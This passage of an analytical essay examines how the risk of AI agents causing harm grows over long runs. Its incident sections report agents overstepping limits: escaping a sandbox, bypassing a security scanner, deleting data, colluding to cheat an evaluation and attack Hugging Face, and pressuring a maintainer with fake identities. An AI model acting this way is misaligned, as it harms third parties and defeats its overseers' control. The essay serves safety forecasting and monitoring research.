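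Zhao's estimates support the same conclusion, though less strongly. No model showed clear evidence of a hazard that falls within tasks. In METR's older data, all five frontier models showed a rising hazard. In the newer data, nine out of ten models showed a rising hazard when Zhao used every task, but none did when he used only the tasks on which METR had timed people.

These results rest on assumptions that can't be checked with METR's data, including that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length and that repeated runs of a task are independent. If several runs fail because they share a faulty server, for example, their matching results look like evidence of a rising hazard. Zhao therefore also compared runs from different batches, which accounts for faults within a batch but not for faults that affect every batch.

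The most important assumption for forecasting is that a four-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for four hours. But a four-hour task may be harder from the first minute, in which case agents can fail more often on long tasks without becoming less reliable as they work. Testing this would require running agents on the same task at several lengths. For now, it seems safest to treat the falling hazard as unproven and the rising one as possible, especially since Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint.

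### Mistakes and recovery

The measured hazard can also fall because agents recover from errors. METR scores the result, so a mistake that the agent repairs doesn't count as a failure. If agents have more chances to notice and repair mistakes in longer tasks, failures per hour will drop even when they make mistakes at a constant rate. Recovery would not lower the rate of damage that can't be undone.

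Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, collected 2,518 agent runs on software, computer terminal and bioinformatics tasks, and had people mark the first wrong step in each. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the 1,122 runs with an identifiable first mistake. They recovered in 72% of software runs but 19% of terminal runs, a difference the researchers attribute to feedback, since a failing software test shows the agent that something is wrong. In both kinds of work, agents that noticed their mistake recovered about as often as agents that didn't. The researchers describe the recovery results as directional because the samples are small.

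In the software runs, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In the terminal runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Rahman and colleagues conclude that one error causes the next. This surely explains some of the clustering, since an agent that has misunderstood a database will keep acting on the misunderstanding. But hard tasks would also produce clusters of errors, for the same reason that they distort METR's curves.

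The position of the first mistake doesn't settle the question either. In the benchmark built from these runs, the median first mistake in failed terminal runs came at step 7, and the median length of those runs was 24 steps. These figures cover only the runs that failed, so they don't show that the danger is concentrated early on. A hazard rate also has to count the runs that passed step 7 without a mistake.

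In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) avoided some of these problems by building artificial tasks with a known number of steps, such as keeping track of account balances. He tested nine models, most of them well behind today's best. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a constant chance of failure per step described the decline in success better than the alternatives he tried. But within the longer runs, the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, and Mittal concludes that the chance of failure per step rises during a run.

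If errors persist, wrong steps will become more common later in a run even when the chance of a first error stays the same. Mittal found that agents rarely recovered after an error. A hazard rate for errors concerns only the first one, so an increase in wrong steps doesn't by itself show that the rate is rising.

Another of Mittal's tasks gives better evidence of a rising hazard. Agents had to follow a chain of links, discovering each link only after opening the one before. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, succeeded on 87% of chains with eight links. If the hazard were constant, it would have succeeded on about 76% of chains with 16 links, but it succeeded on only 13%. However, a smaller Qwen model did better on 16 links than on four, and the rounding of the percentages suggests that each figure comes from only about 15 runs.

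### Less predictable failures

Longer runs may also change the kind of errors agents make. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same questions and coding tasks repeatedly, usually at least 30 times. They divided the error into bias, which a model repeats across attempts, and variance, which changes between attempts. The share due to variance grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

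Harder tasks take longer, so difficulty could have explained this. The authors therefore compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. Variance still made up a larger share of the error in longer attempts, although their success rate was about the same. The errors in longer attempts were therefore less consistent, but not necessarily more common.

Inconsistent errors make a single trial run less informative. An agent that moves a copy of the customer database correctly on Monday may fail on Tuesday with the same instructions. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers to a question reduced the variance, but they note that this is impractical for actions in the world, which an agent often can't undo. Their main measurements compare answers with a correct one or check code against tests, so these don't show whether harmful actions become more common.

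### From failed tasks to harmful actions

METR's curves measure how often models fail tasks, not how often they cause harm, so they can't be used to estimate the rate of harmful actions. If developers trained a model to hand doubtful tasks back to a person, its time horizon might get shorter while its work became safer. The curves also use only whether each run passed or failed, not when anything went wrong.

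Rahman and colleagues did look for harm within runs and found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. The AI models that judged these actions often disagreed. Depending on the judge, between three and 14 of the roughly 1,150 solved runs (about 0.3% to 1.2%) included an irreversible, destructive action.

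Many of the unsafe actions came late in long runs, when the agent's context (the text it can consider at once) was filling up and it cleared files to keep going. The hazard of harm may therefore rise during a run, but counting late accidents isn't enough to show this, because the count leaves out how many runs were still going. Suppose that ten of 10,000 migrations do severe damage in their first 1,000 actions, and another 5,990 finish safely around that point. Of the 4,000 that continue, eight do severe damage in the next 1,000 actions. Accidents have fallen from ten to eight, but the hazard has doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%.

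Survival analysis, the branch of statistics behind Ord's and Hamilton's curves, can make this calculation from logs of individual runs. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to another event, the first step at which an agent makes a "claim" that ends the episode. A run that reaches step 20 without a claim counts as 20 steps without the event, with no assumption about what the agent would have done next. The same method would work with the first harmful action as the event. It would require the step at which each harmful action occurred and the length of every run, including the harmless ones. The runs would also need to repeat the same task, because mixing safe and dangerous tasks would make the hazard of harm appear to fall, just as mixing easy and hard tasks does for failure.

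The result could change forecasts for longer tasks considerably. Assuming a constant hazard, the migration's risk rose from 0.2% to 1.6% when it grew from 2,000 actions to 16,000. If severe failures followed a Weibull curve instead, the longer run's risk would be 0.7% with a k of 0.6 and 4.4% with a k of 1.5. These values of k come from the debate about failed tasks, and no one knows whether severe failures behave similarly.

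The shape also affects whether it is safer to split a long job. Eight separate migrations of 2,000 actions have a combined risk of 1.6% whatever the value of k. Doing the same work in one long run would be safer if the hazard falls during the run, and almost three times as risky if k is 1.5. This comparison assumes that each new run starts afresh. If the danger comes from something the last run left behind, such as a nearly full disk or a backup that is still switched off, starting a new agent won't remove it.

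## What do recorded incidents show about long runs?

Forecasters also look at damage that agents have already caused, because benchmark failure rates don't measure how often agents cause damage. In 2026, AI developers and a British government institute published detailed accounts of agents that went beyond their authority, sometimes over hours or days. To calculate a rate, a forecaster needs the number of runs that went wrong and the total number of comparable runs, but most of the accounts give only the first.

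### A model that kept trying

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes OpenAI's limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a technical barrier. The new model often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

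In one test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only in the company's internal chat, but the model followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox should have prevented this, and earlier models had given up at that point, but after an hour this one found a weakness in the sandbox and made the submission. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The disclosure seems to have done little harm, but OpenAI could not undo it.

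In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, the model bypassed the scanner and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable, so a control that reviews actions one at a time may approve all of them.

OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training the new model to remember them kept its behaviour acceptable for longer. This is reason to suspect that the hazard of harmful actions rises during a run, since an agent that has forgotten a restriction can break it at any later step. But OpenAI gives no figures by run length, so the size of the effect is unknown.

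OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured these failures. The company paused access to the model, built new tests from the incidents, and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can halt it. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine if the command had not timed out. Its severity depends on whether one grades the actual outcome or what could have happened.

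OpenAI then restored limited access, and after several weeks reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards. OpenAI didn't say how many runs the model made before or after the pause, so we can't calculate an incident rate for either period or tell how much the changes lowered it.

### Seven hundred agents, one failure

The week before OpenAI published this account, some of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on six days they spent at OpenAI studying what happened, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

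Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary that about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat that worked across the whole evaluation, and they spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that about 700 of them worked together on the attack on Hugging Face.

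Many of the agents recognised that attacking a real company had nothing to do with their assignment. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one that reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only a few considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

The 1,200 agents are only those that used the message board, and most agents in the evaluation apparently never did, so 700 out of 1,200 (58%) is not the share of all agents that misbehaved. Bouke, reading a chart in OpenAI's technical report, estimates that about 7% of agents used the board at the highest reasoning effort setting and almost none did at the three lowest.

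The 700 agents also don't provide 700 separate pieces of evidence. If the 1,200 had each decided independently, a 95% confidence interval around the 58% would run from about 55% to 61%. But they were reading each other's messages, so one agent's discovery changed what all the others were likely to do. If nobody had posted it, there might have been no attackers. Each agent that joined probably also made others more likely to join, unlike in the earlier example of a vendor whose copies share a flaw, where each copy fails or succeeds independently once the flaw is there.

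A forecaster should therefore treat the intrusion as one failure with 700 participants, and estimate separately how often such failures start and how far they spread. A single event provides little evidence about how often they start, especially when nobody has published how many large evaluations ran without one.

### Tasks that nobody could solve

OpenAI blamed the intrusion on impossible tasks, the model's persistence over long tasks, and messages between agents. There is some evidence that impossible tasks contributed. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and according to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

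Bouke converts this into a ratio. If the agents had discussed 100 tasks, they would have discussed 93 of the 198 unsolved tasks (47%) and seven of the 700 solved ones (1%). An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one, and this ratio is the same however many tasks the agents discussed. OpenAI's 93% is rounded, so the ratio could be anywhere from 44 to 51.

The ratio counts tasks the agents discussed, not attacks they made, so it doesn't mean they were 47 times as likely to break a rule at each attempt. They presumably also spent longer on the tasks they couldn't solve, which gave them more opportunities to break one. In the migration with the missing password, more opportunities made the task almost ten times as risky with no change in the risk per action. To separate the effect of more opportunities from a greater readiness to break rules, we would need the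 number of attempts on each task, which OpenAI's report does not give.

### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident later in July and did publish the total number of runs. Its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), covers 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges between 25 and 28 July. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone.

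Ten of 122 runs is 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5% to 14.4% by Wilson's method. The interval allows for chance variation but assumes that every run was equally likely to go wrong, which was evidently not the case. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that seven models took part and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. The other two came from a single run of another model, which leaves nine of the ten runs for Mythos 5. If each model had made about 17 runs, the rate would be roughly 50% for Mythos 5 and 1% for the other six together. The average of 8.2% would then be far from both rates.

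The test conditions are another reason not to expect a rate of 8.2% in ordinary use. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests models under "deliberately permissive conditions", with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to find out what they can do. The agents also had no explicit list of prohibited online actions, according to a summary of the technical paper by the law firm Pinsent Masons. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe that the challenge had no solution. Nobody sells the models in the configurations that AISI tested. These differences from ordinary use probably raised the rate, but the figures don't show by how much, so there is no sound way to scale them down.

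AISI also singled out this evaluation because something had gone wrong in it. Any overall rate would have to include its uneventful evaluations too.

A laboratory's own count gives a rate nearly 2,000 times lower. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* reports that an unnamed laboratory found six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. This figure may be unreliable because it is third-hand, from a summary of an article sponsored by a security vendor. Both rates could still be correct, since many of the evaluations may have given agents no access to anything real. The laboratory may well also have missed some incidents among so many records.

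### What gets into the record

Bouke's audit, which covers 22 incidents and 102 evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026, is the broadest attempt to compare such cases. It is a preprint by a single author, who chose the questions to suit his own model of how runs end, and its counts describe only the cases he found.

Only one of the 22 incidents, the deletion of a company's production database in July 2025, happened in ordinary use. The others happened in evaluations, internal tests and training. This isn't evidence that deployment is safer than testing, because developers log their tests closely and have begun to publish what goes wrong, while a company whose agent deletes its orders has little reason to announce it.

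In 20 of the 22 incidents, the environment allowed the agent to have an effect outside its authorised scope. In 19, an environment that should have been isolated had a route to the internet. Bouke takes this as a sign that persistent agents and permissive environments combine to produce these events, which seems right for the individual cases. But the 20 in 22 figure doesn't measure how often environments fail, because blocked attempts are rarely reported. Even if sandboxes stopped 999 of every 1,000 attempts, most published incidents would still involve the attempts that got through.

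In six of the incidents, the agent couldn't complete its task within its authority, and in nine others, it's unclear from the reports whether it could. A second person coded the same reports without seeing Bouke's answers, and the two agreed on this question only 55% of the time. They agreed 77% of the time on whether the agent stopped. Bouke counted 13 cases in which the agent carried on and five in which the reports don't record whether it did.

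The remaining four cases show that agents sometimes do stop. Google's Gemini broke off all three of its intrusions once it recognised that the target was real. A research model from Anthropic stopped its attack after realising that the computer it had broken into had nothing to do with its challenge. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task with a command that didn't work because of a configuration error, and then tried to give up seven more times. A log that recorded only how the run ended would make this agent look as persistent as the ones that never tried to stop. (In the fourth case, an Anthropic model reported its concerns to regulators and journalists, which its operator hadn't authorised either.)

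Counts for recent months are also incomplete, because incidents come to light slowly. An OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, and the public learned of it on 24 September. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at a security company writes that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police and that nobody detected it for 72 days. He counts roughly 30 incidents that four laboratories disclosed between July and October, and puts the real number at over 80. Both figures are his own, and his company sells security products, but the delays alone mean that a quarter with few recorded incidents may later turn out to have had more.

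### What evaluations leave out

Evaluations could fill this gap, since whoever runs one knows how many runs there were. Bouke checked what each of the 102 recorded.

| What the evaluation recorded | Number out of 102 |
|---|---|
| Actions out of scope, or results that broke the task's specification | 87 |
| Safe stopping, as an outcome of its own | 26 |
| Both of these | 20 |
| Blocked attempts, at least partly separate from successful ones | 23 |
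| Running out of time or attempts, at least partly separate from failure | 20 |
| Step-by-step records, released at least in part | 26 |
| Everything needed to estimate how the risk builds up | 0 |

Most evaluations count a run that reached its limit as an ordinary failure. Suppose 100 agents start a test with a limit of 50 steps, and 30 are marked as failed. If those 30 gave up at step five, only 70 agents reached the later steps, but if they worked until step 50, all 100 did. The hazard rate at step 40 depends on how many agents were still running then, so readers can't calculate it from the published result.

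Another obstacle is that the evaluations counted attempts in 17 units, from a single tool call to a minute of running time. For 90 of the evaluations, the published material didn't show whether the agent knew its limit, so nobody can judge whether the results would carry over to a test with another limit.

### Harm in ordinary work

Many of the best-documented incidents come from cybersecurity tests, in which the agent's job was to attack something. Evidence about office work is thinner. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) collects 596 records of agent runs with harmless instructions, working tools and no attacker. In one example, a user asks an agent to compare hotels and the agent books one. In another, an agent rescheduling a meeting sends private notes to the wrong person.

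A risky step appears in 430 of the 596 runs, but that share doesn't measure how often agents cause harm. The researchers generated most of the runs with a model and planted the risky steps in them, and half of the 60 runs based on real office work are risky by design.

The benchmark tests how well a reviewer can find the harm. On a score that penalises both misses and false alarms, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 80 out of 100 for telling risky runs from safe ones, but only 36 for finding the risky step and naming what was wrong with it. These were the clearer cases, because the researchers kept only runs that all three human checkers accepted. A model used to count harmful actions in real logs will probably miss some.

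Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* is one researcher's account of working mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The researcher gives no counts, but found cheating quite common on very hard tasks in long autonomous runs and expects far less of it in typical software work with a user close by. The researcher also reports that AI reviewers are much more likely to miss cheating when nobody tells them to look for it.

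Failure rates in experiments can depend heavily on the conditions tested. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying et al., 2026), which Bouke cites, reports loss of control in 55% of runs when the researchers had weakened the agent's restrictions and a forbidden action was possible. The rate was at most 10% when either or both of these conditions were absent. The rate reached 87% when the agent worked from a condensed history that left out the limits on its authority.

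Agents on long runs often have to work from a condensed history because the full one no longer fits in context. This could be one way the forgetting OpenAI observed leads to harm. But the researchers deliberately left out the limits, so the 87% applies only when the limits are missing. A forecast would also need the probability that they are lost in normal use.

At the other extreme, a study of reasoning effort found no unauthorised tool call in 840 runs. Bouke points out that the test software blocked the forbidden tools, so no attempt could have succeeded. In a third experiment, by Davidovich and colleagues, strict permissions blocked an action in 33% of 2,051 trials, and some agents then carried on until they ran out of time. An engineer who wants a rate for her own migration would need tests with permissions like hers.

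### Reporting near misses

On 16 October 2026, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary US guidance on incidents of this kind. The guidance uses the term "super intelligence", the US government's official name for AI since a recent executive order. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, it defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. A near miss falls short of this but carries a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

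A count of control incidents would miss some of the harm that matters to a vendor. The definition excludes actions that an adversary caused, for example by planting instructions in a file the agent reads, even if a customer loses data as a result. The guidance is also aimed mainly at training and evaluation. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes its emphasis on "pre-deployment" agents with reduced safeguards.

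The most useful request in the guidance for forecasting may be that organisations preserve rejected actions and tool calls when they investigate an incident. Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 tasks, and in 41 of them an agent attempts something out of bounds. The sandbox blocks 40 of the attempts and lets one through. An incident report would show one failure in 10,000 tasks. If the blocked attempts were also recorded, a customer whose own systems would stop only half of such attempts could forecast about 20 failures in 10,000 tasks, provided agents tried as often there as in the laboratory.

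The estimate would also be much firmer. After a single event, the 95% interval for the expected number of events in 10,000 runs stretches from 0.03 to 5.6, and the top is about 220 times the bottom. After 41 events, it stretches from 29 to 56, and the top is less than twice the bottom. (Both intervals assume that the events are independent, so 41 agents sharing a message board wouldn't qualify.)

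Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of similar runs that ended without incident, which proposals for incident reports tend to leave out. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* recommends recording the agent's assignment and tools, what it did, how people detected and contained the incident, and what effect it had. Bouke's list adds whether the task was possible, whether the agent could stop, and how many agents took part, but neither proposal includes the number of runs without incident.

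There is still time to include a count of runs in common reporting formats, which participants in a NIST workshop have called for, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The count wouldn't make laboratories fully comparable, because reporting is voluntary and a laboratory that searches its logs more thoroughly will find more near misses. Forecasters would also need to know how each laboratory searched, or they could wrongly conclude that the most careful one is the most dangerous.

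## Why does a good typical record say little about rare severe failures?

An engineer who watches thirty migrations will probably not see the rare loss that accounts for most of the expected harm, and a much larger sample can be just as misleading.

Suppose one task in 10,000 costs its owner $10 million and every other task costs $10 in small corrections. The true average is about $1,010 per task, and $1,000 of that comes from the rare disaster. No sample of 1,000 tasks can give an estimate close to that average. About 90% of such samples contain no disaster and give an average of $10, while a sample with one disaster gives an average of about $10,000, which is ten times too high.

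The usual margin of error doesn't account for a rare disaster that is missing from the sample. If the ordinary costs are spread evenly between $5 and $15, a sample of 1,000 without a disaster gives an average of $10, plus or minus about 18 cents. The margin is narrow because it depends on how much the costs in the sample vary, and they don't include the $10 million loss.

### What a success rate leaves out

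Benchmarks usually report averages too. To see what these miss, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models did 165 general assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from another called τ-bench, where an agent can change bookings and issue refunds. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, simulated broken tools and changed the format of the data. They divide reliability into four dimensions:

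- consistency, or whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task;
- robustness, or whether it copes with faults and small changes;
- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches its results;
- safety, which they define narrowly as how often the agent breaks the rules of its task and how serious the violations are.

Two agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task scores 0.64. Only the first agent's owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

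Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, even though newer models were much more accurate. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when given the same instructions in different words.

Recent models broke far fewer rules than earlier ones, and serious violations were rare. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

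Their separate safety score has a similar problem, because it multiplies the rate of violations by their average severity. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1, so an agent that commits a low-severity violation on 4% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as an agent that commits a high-severity one on 1%. These weights make a high-severity violation four times as bad as a low-severity one, but in the migration example, losing the records cost 5,000 times as much as a nuisance. Five attempts at 26 tasks also make only 130 runs, and a model with a true serious violation rate of 2% could get through all of them without one.

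### The rule of three

A short calculation gives the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record. Suppose an agent has done n runs without the failure of interest, and each run independently has the same chance p of failing. The probability of such a record is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The conventional 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

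(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is about 1% after 300 clean runs and about 0.1% after 3,000. Other confidence levels change only the constant, which is 4.6 for 99% and 0.7 for 50%. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that the true rate lies below the bound.

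The engineer who would accept one severe failure in 500 nights needs 1,497 clean test migrations to support that figure. An agent whose risk was exactly one in 500 would pass this test only 5% of the time, and an agent ten times safer would pass about 74% of the time. If the agent fails once during the test, she would need about 2,370 migrations in total. This target is realistic because a laboratory can run thousands of simulated migrations at once, but supporting a risk of one in a million would take three million clean runs.

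A clean record also can't show whether an agent has become safer. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 2,000 sampled outputs per model typically contain no failures, which gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. By the rule of three, that limit is 0.15%. If further training cut a model's failure rate from one in 10,000 to one in a million, its chance of a clean record over 2,000 runs would rise only from 82% to 99.8%, so both versions would most likely have clean records. When there are no failures to count, some forecasters extrapolate from near misses.

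The rule of three assumes that somebody would notice every failure. If the reviewer catches only a third of them, the bound rises from 3/n to 9/n. Reviewers may well miss the other two-thirds, given how poorly AI models located the risky step in HINTBench's office tasks.

Repeating the same few tasks can also make a record look stronger than it is. Suppose an agent always destroys data on one kind of database, which makes up 1% of all databases, and never on any other. Running the agent once on each of 3,000 randomly chosen databases would almost certainly reveal the problem. Running it 100 times on each of 30 randomly chosen databases would also produce 3,000 runs, but would have a 74% chance of missing the problem. Even varied tests are useful only if they resemble the work people delegate.

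### Short tests and long tasks

Developers often test agents on shorter tasks than the tasks people will delegate. Suppose an agent has completed 3,000 one-hour runs without a severe failure, and its owner wants to give it a 100-hour task. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on its hazard rate is 0.1% per hour. If the hazard is constant, the risk over the 100-hour task could still be as high as 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%.

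If the hazard can rise during a task, the one-hour runs give no upper bound on the risk in longer tasks, because nobody has observed the agent after the first hour. An agent that deletes files only when its context fills in the sixth hour would pass any number of one-hour tests. Under the Weibull curves from the debate about failed tasks, the same 3,000 clean hours allow a risk of up to 1.6% if the shape parameter k is 0.6, and up to 63% if k is 1.5.

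Thirty clean runs of the full 100-hour task also total 3,000 hours and give the same 9.5% bound. Unlike the bound from the short runs, this one holds whether the hazard rises or falls during the task, because each run covers every hour. For an owner who doesn't know how the hazard changes, 30 long runs are therefore better evidence than 3,000 short ones.

### Aircraft and cars

Engineers faced this problem in aircraft control software long before AI agents existed. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so a tester with one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure, and a tester with 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. Showing with 95%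 confidence that the failure rate is no higher than this would take three times as long, even if the system never failed during testing.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, assumed a constant failure rate. They point out in a footnote that a changing rate would require even more testing, because testers would have to put the system into states typical of each moment in the mission and measure the rate in those states.

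Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies of an aircraft system for testing. Copies of an AI agent are much cheaper, but the tester still has to decide whether each run went well. Butler and Finelli warn that checking a program's answer often takes much longer than producing it. This is probably also true of a migration, where the tester might not learn that orders are missing until a customer asks about one.

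In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The table shows how many miles it would take to support various claims about self-driving cars at 95% confidence, and how long 100 cars would need to cover them, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

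| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, given a clean record | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true one, if that equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| The rate is lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

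The last row also requires an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement. A clean record is the easiest claim to test and the least informative.

By 2016, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a fatal crash. Under the rule of three, that record was compatible with a death rate as high as about 210 times the human rate. Fortune (2016) quotes Paddock as saying that even ten million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety and reliability. This is right for deaths, because ten million miles without one would still be compatible with a rate 27 times the human rate. But it is too strong for injuries, for which the report Paddock co-wrote puts the requirement at 3.9 million injury-free miles.

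The same formulas apply to agents. If human engineers lost data in one migration out of 500 and an agent was actually 20% safer, its vendor would need about 62,000 test migrations to show it. To estimate the expected cost per task of the $10 million disaster at the start of this section to within 20%, a forecaster would need to see about 96 such disasters. If one happened in every 10,000 tasks, that would take about 960,000 tasks, and if those tasks were real jobs, the disasters would do about $960 million of damage.

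### What the forecaster believed beforehand

The rule of three uses only the test results. A forecaster usually knows more, such as how earlier versions of the agent behaved, and a Bayesian calculation can include that knowledge. The calculation starts with a *prior*, the forecaster's degree of belief in each possible failure rate before the test. It then multiplies the belief in each rate by the probability of the observed record at that rate.

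Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, did this for a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. At a constant hazard rate λ, the chance of such a record is e^(−λt₀). If the forecaster considered all hazard rates equally believable beforehand, the chance of another t hours without a failure is the average of e^(−λt), weighted by e^(−λt₀):

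∫ e^(−λ(t₀ + t)) dλ / ∫ e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A forecaster who starts from this kind of ignorance and sees no failures for some period therefore has only even odds that the next period of the same length will also be free of failures. To reach even odds of a billion hours without a failure, the forecaster would first have to observe a billion hours without one.

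For the agent with 3,000 clean hours, the formula gives a 3.2% risk of a severe failure on the next 100-hour task. This is lower than the 9.5% upper bound because the formula averages over the plausible hazard rates. The risk rises quickly with further use. If a vendor's first 10,000 tasks had no severe failures and its customers run another 100,000 the next year, the chance of at least one severe failure that year is 91%.

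Littlewood and Strigini admit that their prior is unrealistic. It gives the same probability to a hazard rate between one and two failures an hour as to one between zero and one. They also tried another common prior for representing ignorance, which favours low hazard rates, but it gives no usable prediction when the record contains no failures.

An informed prior avoids this, but the conclusion then depends heavily on the prior. In another of their examples, a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and an observer wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for another million hours. The observer must have put that chance at about 46% before the test, so the 1,000 hours add only about four percentage points.

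The table shows the same dependence for an AI agent. Suppose three forecasters agree that the agent either never causes severe failures or causes them in 2 of every 10,000 tasks, but disagree about which is more likely. Each cell gives the probability that the agent causes severe failures.

| Clean tasks | Cautious forecaster | Undecided forecaster | Confident forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 50% | 10% |
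| 1,000 | 88% | 45% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 55% | 12% | 1.5% |
| 30,000 | 2% | 0.2% | 0.03% |

A thousand clean tasks barely change any forecaster's mind, and after 10,000 the cautious forecaster still thinks the agent is probably dangerous. The forecasters come close to agreement only after tens of thousands of tasks. If the dangerous agent failed one task in ten instead, fewer than 100 clean tasks would convince them all. A clean record is therefore much weaker evidence against rare failures than against frequent ones.

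### When the system changes

Experience with earlier systems would justify a confident prior about a new system only if the new one is similar. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method whose products have all met the required standard. If an observer knew nothing about the method beforehand and has seen n successes in n attempts, the chance that the next product also meets the standard is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a company whose last five models were all safe enough, the chance that the next one will be too is 6/7, or 86%. They consider this optimistic because it assumes that the new product is like the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software. AI models seem no easier to compare.

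Even a repair can weaken the evidence from a clean record, because a model retrained after an incident may have a fault that the old version didn't. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a fix except by running the repaired system for a long time without failure.

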